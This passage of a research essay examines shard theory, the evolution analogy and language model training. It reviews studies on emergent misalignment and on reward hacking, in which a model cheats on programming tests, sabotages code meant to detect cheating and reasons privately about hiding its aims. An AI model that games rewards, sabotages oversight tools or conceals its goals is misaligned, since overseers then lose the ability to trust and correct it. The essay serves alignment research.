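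The reply is convincing because AI trainers, like the breeder, select for behaviour they can see and hope it comes from the motive they want. Loyalty to the selected traits helps only if those traits include that motive. The robot that follows the blue jar is loyal to what its training selected, but it lacks the motive its trainers wanted.

### The book and its critics

In January 2026, *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a forum post, criticized the use of the analogy in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The post attributes to the book the claim that the "goal" of genes is to make as many copies of a molecule as possible. It objects that a cell could copy its DNA a few extra times using very few extra resources, but selection does not favour this because it favours passing on traits to offspring. By that standard, most people are partly aligned, since they want a future with many people like themselves.

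The post adds that evolution produces a set of genes, not an individual brain. Expecting genes to guarantee that every adult will value an abstract idea, whatever their upbringing, is like expecting engineers to produce a well-meaning AI by choosing only the network's architecture and training settings, which no engineer is trying to do. Its author also thinks that direct experiments on AI systems have made analogies to evolution obsolete, much as knowing about a particular war makes the average death toll of past wars irrelevant.

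One reader welcomed the point about molecules but was not persuaded that people are aligned. People have far more babies than chance would produce but far fewer than they could, and the reader would call an AI misaligned if it related to its training signal in a similar way. Another reader pointed out that gradient descent has no goals either, so it does not matter that evolution has none.

A third reader offered a minimal defence that does not depend on evolution. When training makes a complicated system score well, people can't tell from the score *how* the system achieves it, so they can't safely infer what it will do in new situations without studying it further. In this argument, evolution is one example among several. The post itself accepts a weak version, that a selection process *can* produce minds whose goals differ from what it selected for.

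This lesson holds, and the coin experiments with small networks support it more directly than evolution does. But it doesn't show how often such gaps arise or how large they are. The sceptic in *The Standard Analogy* points out that engineers constantly train networks for very specific tasks and get what they trained for. The claim in the book's title depends on the gaps being common, large and hard to correct, and human evolution cannot establish any of that.

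Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain more generally that their critics in AI safety offer no standard argument or single text that they can answer. A reader responded that Yudkowsky had long ago anticipated opponents who would accept only empirical evidence. In the case of fitness, at least, part of the dispute is empirical, because researchers can vary which concepts a network has when it receives reward.

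### What indifference to fitness can show

If values attach only to concepts a learner has when reward arrives, shard theory predicts that people will not be born valuing fitness. Learning about fitness later does not make them care about it either. A biologist who learns what selection favoured has learned a fact about her origins, but her existing values give her no reason to make fitness her goal. The coffee robot would be in the same position if it read about caffeine and the heart after its habits had formed.

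The prediction follows less directly for people alive today, who may learn about fitness at fifteen and go on receiving rewards for decades. For them, shard theory also needs the claim that thinking about fitness rarely leads to reward, which seems right for most people. A student may win praise for explaining fitness in an exam, but on Turner's account this would strengthen her interest in the subject, not a desire to have many children.

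People can also come to care about ideas that none of their ancestors had. In a discussion of Pope's views, someone mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who seems to care about how many lives the distant future could contain. No reward in his childhood could have depended on that. Another participant replied that culture took thousands of years to produce the idea of a long future that people can affect, and that trainers could pass such goals to an AI by having it imitate human thought. On a shard theorist's account, knowledge gained late can lead a person to care about something new if it connects to a value they already have. Someone who cares about other people's lives, for example, can extend that concern to people not yet born.

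Yudkowsky and Soares can still claim that a mind with settled values will not adopt the criterion that shaped it just because it discovers what the criterion was. This counts against the hope that an AI will become good once it is clever enough to understand what its makers wanted. But they cannot infer from human evolution that training is unable to make a mind care about a concept it already has, because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have made them care about.

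Pope may be right about why evolution failed, and so right to give the analogy little weight, but that removes an argument for pessimism without supplying one for optimism. In one discussion, a critic suggested that evolution had succeeded only with easier targets than fitness, and that it had millions of attempts with little risk of global catastrophe. One of Pope's allies replied that evolution makes alignment look easy, since people reliably come to value things that bring frequent feedback, such as food, love and revenge. Trainers can reward a concept that evolution could not reach, but they still have to avoid rewarding a proxy that accompanies it.

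## Since 2023: language models, which learn concepts first and are reinforced later

A language model learns by prediction long before it gets any reward. In *pretraining*, engineers train a network to predict the next token in a vast amount of text. They then turn it into an assistant through *post-training*. This usually begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, where the model learns to predict example answers to users' requests. *Preference optimization* may follow, which makes the answers people preferred more likely than the ones they rejected. Many models also get reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming tasks, where a program can check the answer and give a reward.

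The baby in the juice story has only a few rough concepts when she gets her first rewards, whereas a language model has already trained on novels, court judgments and arguments about fairness, and can usually predict what people will call cruel or dishonest.

### What the order does to "together"

The claim that the same events build values and concepts is false for most of a language model's concepts, because those concepts form without reward. The claim that values and concepts grow alternately fits language models only slightly better, since the main switch from learning concepts to forming values happens once, when pretraining ends. The weakest reading, that values are made out of concepts the agent already has, fits language models easily.

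Pretraining may supply values as well as concepts. To predict the next line of a novel, a model has to track what each character wants, so it learns to write as a kind person or a swindler would. These tendencies influence its output in some contexts and not in others, so they count as values in shard theory's broad sense, although no reward produced them.

Supervised fine-tuning blurs the line further. Its update is

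change in weights = step size × gradient of log π(token in the example)

Training on example answers uses the REINFORCE update with the reward fixed at 1, except that the person who wrote the example, not the model, chose the action. A shard theorist could therefore count every example answer as a reinforcement event. But pretraining applies the same update to every token of ordinary text, so by that standard all of a model's learning would be reinforcement, and Pope and Turner could no longer say that the world model comes from prediction and values come from reward.

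Learning concepts before reinforcement can make caring easier to produce. Suppose pretraining leaves the jar robot representing decaf three times as strongly as colour. Contents then contribute nine times as much to its score as colour does. When the total reaches 4, contents supply 3.6 and colour 0.4, so after a swap the robot takes the decaf 96.1% of the time, compared with 50% for the robot that represented both equally.

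However, a pretrained model also has a concept of the person grading it, which reward could strengthen instead. It also knows about many things that post-training never connects to its decisions. Learning concepts first therefore makes it easier to train a model to care about something, but it also allows the model to know about more things without caring about them.

### How many weights reinforcement changes

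If reward mostly connects existing concepts to decisions, we might expect reinforcement learning to change a model less than pretraining or supervised fine-tuning does. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning, which it defined to include preference optimization. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights had not changed. DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept 86% of its weights after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

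The changed weights were spread over nearly all layers. When the researchers repeated the training but updated only those weights, they got almost the same model. They think reinforcement learning changes so few weights mainly because it trains a model on text close to what it already writes. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own correct answers, without any reinforcement learning algorithm, left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while preference optimization on unfamiliar text left less than 8% unchanged.

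Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, attribute much of this apparent lack of change to rounding. Models usually store their weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), a change alters the stored number only if it exceeds about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 would have to move by about 0.00008. If each training step moves it by 0.000003, a typical learning rate for this stage, the stored number changes only after about 26 steps in the same direction.

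When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the weights that had appeared unchanged now showed changes. With a measure that allows for rounding, they found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. The two methods therefore do differ, but the count of unchanged weights depends partly on how a computer stores numbers.

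Training five models from the same starting point, on different data and with different algorithms, tended to change the same weights. In one set of weights, the overlap was 0.58, compared with 0.43 expected by chance. But *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the changes in two reinforced models were nearly orthogonal, meaning that their directions were unrelated. Both findings can be true because two runs can change the same weights in orthogonal directions, as when one changes two weights by +1 and +1 and the other changes them by +1 and −1. The pretrained network seems to influence which weights change more than the direction of the changes.

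These results fit the idea that reinforcement reuses what a network already knows, but they are weak evidence about values. One weight on "decaf" determines whether the contents of the jar affect the jar robot's choice. A language model could likewise acquire an important value through a small change to its weights, or keep the same values while most of its weights change.

### Whether reinforcement adds abilities

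Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reward teaches models to solve problems they could not solve before. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts succeeded. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

chance of solving it in *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a pretrained model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After reinforcement, it solves one 60% of the time and never solves the other.

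| Attempts | Average before reinforcement | Average after reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 30% |
| 128 | 92.5% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. The reinforced models did better with a few attempts, but the base models overtook them when both had many. With 128 attempts on one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its reinforced version. The researchers also read the reasoning behind the base models' rare successes to check that they were not guesses, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 very hard problems. They concluded that reinforcement made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but taught them no new kinds of reasoning.

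*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that the result depends on the task, the size of the model and the settings for generating answers. On math competition problems, a base model with 7 billion parameters eventually overtook its reinforced version, but one with 32 billion never did.

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) offers a good explanation for the disagreement. The researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 steps. Reinforcement did not increase the number of these problems that the models could solve in 128 attempts. But rewarding the models on problems with 11 to 14 steps, which they could only sometimes solve, also enabled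 them to solve harder problems. Reinforcement on problems that were far too hard was less effective, because a model that never succeeds gets no reward.

Another of their experiments is closer to shard theory's claim about concepts. The researchers wrote the same kinds of arithmetic problems as stories in different settings, such as a zoo or a school. If examples from one setting made up none of pretraining, or only 0.1%, reinforcement did not make the model's skills carry over to that setting. If very simple examples from the setting made up 1%, it did, even for problems with 20 steps. Reinforcement extended the model's skills to the unfamiliar setting only after the model had learned the setting's basics through prediction. The experiment tested skills, not values, but the same limit presumably applies to values.

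### When a model's opinions are set

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the opinions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models expressed during post-training. The researchers asked the models 550 questions about 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o judge how strongly each answer expressed support, opposition or neutrality. They defined a model's "value" on a topic as its average probability of expressing each of these stances.

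Supervised fine-tuning changed these opinions quickly. One Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with an earlier chatbot, became 38 percentage points more neutral about immigration, mostly in the first 9% of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of artificial instructions and answers, became only 1 point more neutral but 15 points more supportive. These shifts matched the training examples, as 72% of the relevant answers in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Both collections were meant mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

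Preference optimization usually changed the opinions less, although one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points. Bhatia and colleagues noticed that the preferred and rejected answers in standard collections mostly differ in style, so they built a collection of 9,453 prompts in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. Training a Llama model to prefer the supportive answers on immigration had very different effects depending on the algorithm:

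- Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns straight from the pairs of answers, raised support by 53 points.
- SimPO, which stops adjusting once the preferred answer is sufficiently more likely than the other, raised it by 15 points.
- PPO, which first learns a reward from the pairs and then reinforces the model's own answers, did not change it.

PPO is the closest of the three to the reinforcement in the juice story, and it had the least effect. However, this version of PPO penalized the model for moving away from its starting point, and the model's opinions changed more when the researchers weakened the penalty. The experiment therefore shows that engineers can prevent reward from changing values, not that reward is bad at changing them.

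The same pattern appears in larger commercial models. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), a team at Google DeepMind gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning and compared them with the released models. The fine-tuned and released models had very similar results on moral dilemmas, harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests, and cheating on programming tasks. The team had not expected this and cautions that it may not hold for other models.

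Shard theory's emphasis on reward may still be relevant to language models even if most of their conduct comes from imitating examples, because the examples may come from models that were themselves reinforced. Fine-tuning would then pass on tendencies that reward created in those other models. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind discusses "hereditary" traits of fine-tuned Gemini models, such as confusion about dates, and reports that removing examples with an undesirable trait often does surprisingly little to remove the trait. The model evidently learns more from the examples than the behaviours they openly display.

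Neither study tests whether a model cares about something as an end in itself. Asking a model for its opinion is much like asking the coffee robot which jar it ought to take, and a model that argues for immigration may do nothing for immigrants when it has the chance.

### Preferences from the start or afterwards

The most direct test of whether values and knowledge should form together would be to train one model on human preferences from the beginning and another only after it had learned from text. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) reports an early version of this test, using models with 124 million parameters. An automatic scorer rated every sentence in the training text, for instance for offensive language. In the most successful method, each sentence got a tag marking it as good or bad, and the model learned to predict the tags along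 with the text. The researchers later started the model with the "good" tag to get acceptable text.

This reduced the average score for offensive language from 0.0141 to 0.0011. For leaks of personal information, the researchers compared three schedules.

| When training used the tags | Score for leaking personal information |
|---|---|
| From the start | 0.0013 |
| Second half only | 0.0018 |
| Roughly the last tenth | 0.0023 |

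Starting early also made the models more resistant to hostile prompts. After ten rounds of increasingly effective prompts, the model trained with tags from the start leaked about as much as the model given tags only in the last tenth of training had leaked after one round.

This seems to favour learning values and knowledge together, but the models that started early also saw far more tagged text, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of early feedback from that of more feedback. Korbak and colleagues stress the quantity of feedback. They also tried reinforcement learning, but left it out because the results were not competitive.

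Their best method also fits poorly with shard theory's argument against a goal slot. The model learns to produce both good and bad sentences, and a tag at the start determines which kind it will write. Changing the tag would change the model's behavior but not its knowledge. Ordinary training therefore produced a goal slot, though a crude one with only two settings.

A larger experiment in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) varied the timing more carefully. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. For some models, they added invented articles, stories and lectures in which AI systems faced temptations such as avoiding shutdown and chose either well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the text. The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in thousands of scenarios.

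| Text about AI in pretraining | Bad choices, scenarios like those in the documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The models then went through identical supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good stories chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The effect of early prediction therefore survived later training, although Tice and colleagues did not test the kind of reinforcement learning now common for reasoning models. The bad stories had no such lasting effect, and after post-training the model trained on them chose badly less often than the ordinary one.

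Adding the good stories only in the last 1% of base training worked nearly as well. After post-training, those models chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models trained on the stories throughout. This is evidence against the idea that values must form alongside knowledge from early on. At least for these choices, a network that had already learned nearly all its concepts could still acquire the tendency to choose well.

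The experiment also complicates the distinction between knowing and caring. Nobody rewarded these models for good choices. They learned fictional claims about what AI assistants do, and acted accordingly when told that they were AI assistants. A model can know that cruelty is wrong without being kind, but a belief about what *this* assistant would do can directly affect its behaviour, because the model produces the assistant's words by predicting them. A scenario with two answers still can't show how strongly a model would hold to its choice in a long task with something at stake.

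### A narrow lesson that spread

*Emergent Misalignment* (2025) showed that training a language model on one narrow task can change its behaviour on unrelated ones, which one might not expect if values depend on context. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, without any warning about the security holes. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions.

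As a control, the researchers trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user said the code was for a class on computer security. This copy showed almost none of the broader misbehaviour. The code was the same, so the difference must have come from what writing it meant in each situation. In a third version, the training code was insecure only when the request contained a certain trigger phrase, and the resulting model misbehaved on other tasks mainly when the phrase appeared.

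Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples, but in November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a similar result from reinforcement learning, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where such cheating was possible. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, about half its answers involved private reasoning about hiding its real aims.

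Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved on some tasks in which it acted as an agent. Changing the instructions during reinforcement to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. The model then cheated just as much but misbehaved 75 to 90% less elsewhere.

This result strongly supports Turner's claim that a reward function alone does not determine what an agent values. The model did the same kind of cheating for the same rewards, but the effect on its other behaviour depended on how it understood the task. On Turner's account, reward strengthened "do what these instructions allow" in one case and something closer to "deceive the people in charge" in the other.

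### Local shards or a whole character

The spread of bad behaviour is harder to reconcile with the idea that shards grow from similar reinforcement events, since nobody had trained the model to praise tyrants. A shard theorist can reply that training strengthened a general concept, such as harming someone who trusts you, which also applies outside programming. The control with the security class is consistent with this reply. But the theory lacks the precise definition that Chan had asked for, so it would have fitted a change confined to programming equally well.

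*The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic, develops another explanation. During pretraining, a model learns to portray many characters. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the assistant, and the model's answers largely reflect that character's traits. Training on insecure code is evidence about the assistant's character, and a character who secretly sabotages users' programs probably has other bad traits.

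One can express the idea with Bayes' rule:

P(character | examples) ∝ P(character) × P(examples | character)

Suppose the model initially assigns a 1% probability to the assistant being malicious and 99% to it being well-meaning. A malicious assistant would slip insecure code into half its answers, and a well-meaning one would include it by mistake in a tenth. After three insecure answers, the odds that the assistant is malicious are 5³, or 125, times higher, which raises the probability to about 56%. If the user had asked for insecure code for a class, both kinds of assistant would supply it equally often, so the probability would stay at 1%.

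Evidence from inside the models supports this account. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) identified a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that it linked to a toxic character. In ordinary text, the pattern was strongly active on quotations from morally dubious people. Strengthening it produced misbehaviour, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in models that already misbehaved. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour. If pretraining already supplied the character, it makes sense that so little training could bring it out or suppress it.

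Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) found, in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, that a network can learn to misbehave in one area only, but learns broad misbehaviour more easily. (This is Ed Turner, not the Alex Turner of shard theory.) Narrow training also does not seem to stay in a narrow part of the network. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found, in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, that training on a narrow subject strongly biases a model's internal activity, so that researchers can work out the subject from it.

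A single well-defined character doesn't explain all the results either. With 6,000 examples, the simple Bayesian calculation implies that the assistant is almost certainly malicious, but GPT-4o gave bad answers to only about a fifth of the selected questions. The trigger phrase could turn the misbehaviour on, and MacDiarmid's model behaved well in conversation but not always as an agent. If there are characters, the context helps determine which one the model portrays. That is close to Pope and Turner's original claim, except that the influences come in large bundles that the model learned from text.

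Tice and colleagues report that positive stories about AI in pretraining did not protect a model from emergent misalignment. This result is compatible with the character account, even though such stories should have made a malicious assistant seem less likely. In the calculation above, lowering the initial probability of a malicious assistant from 1% to 0.1% only delays the change, and the probability still reaches 11% after three insecure answers and 76% after five. After thousands of examples, it would be high from nearly any starting point.

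Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour the assistant's character explains. The network might be a neutral simulator with no aims beyond those of the characters it portrays, or it might have aims of its own that could affect how the character behaves. If the network is neutral, asking whether the model cares about honesty means asking about the assistant, but if it has its own aims, even a sincerely honest assistant would not settle the question. Researchers could distinguish broad characters from narrower shards by rewarding one bad trait and checking whether others rise by the amounts expected from their association in ordinary text. If models became cruel after training on insecure code only because many fictional saboteurs are cruel, pretraining on stories about kind saboteurs should weaken the link.

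### Whether a model's preferences form one utility function

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues report that language models' preferences grow more coherent as the models become more capable. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving money or saving lives, and averaged over both orders in which the two could appear. They then fitted a utility to each outcome:

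P(*x* preferred to *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ measures how much that utility varies, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0.5, and σ is 0.5 for both, the model should choose the first about 76% of the time.

This formula fitted the choices of larger models better, and those models had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z*, and *z* to *x*. In the largest models, cycles occurred less than 1% of the time. Some preferences were disturbing. By one estimate, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which its developers probably didn't intend.

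If such preferences stayed the same in every situation, they would be evidence against the view that an agent has many contextual values. Shard theorists allow that shards may merge into a utility function, but growing coherence would suggest that this happens early, without any deliberate bargain among shards. The models could also have acquired much of this coherence from text, where people often rank outcomes consistently.

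However, the experiment mostly measures consistency within one setting among many, a short question about two described outcomes. The person who prefers juice at the fridge and company on the sofa chooses consistently in each place. A researcher who questioned her only at the fridge would find a coherent utility function and wrongly conclude that it also explained her choices on the sofa.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that the measured preferences carry over to other settings. It found that the preferences surveys attribute to language models shift considerably with the format of the question, and that a model's answers on some topics poorly predict its answers on others. Forcing a model to choose can also create an apparent preference where it would otherwise have rated the outcomes equal. Mazeika and colleagues can answer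 that random choices would not become more consistent as models improve. That is a good reason to think the answers have some real structure, but not to think that the same structure guides the model when it writes code or runs a business.

A utility function fitted to the good answers MacDiarmid's cheating model gave in chat would have mispredicted its behavior in some agentic tasks. So to show that a model has one set of preferences, researchers would have to estimate its utilities from questions and then use them to predict its choices in long tasks, under different instructions and with real tools.
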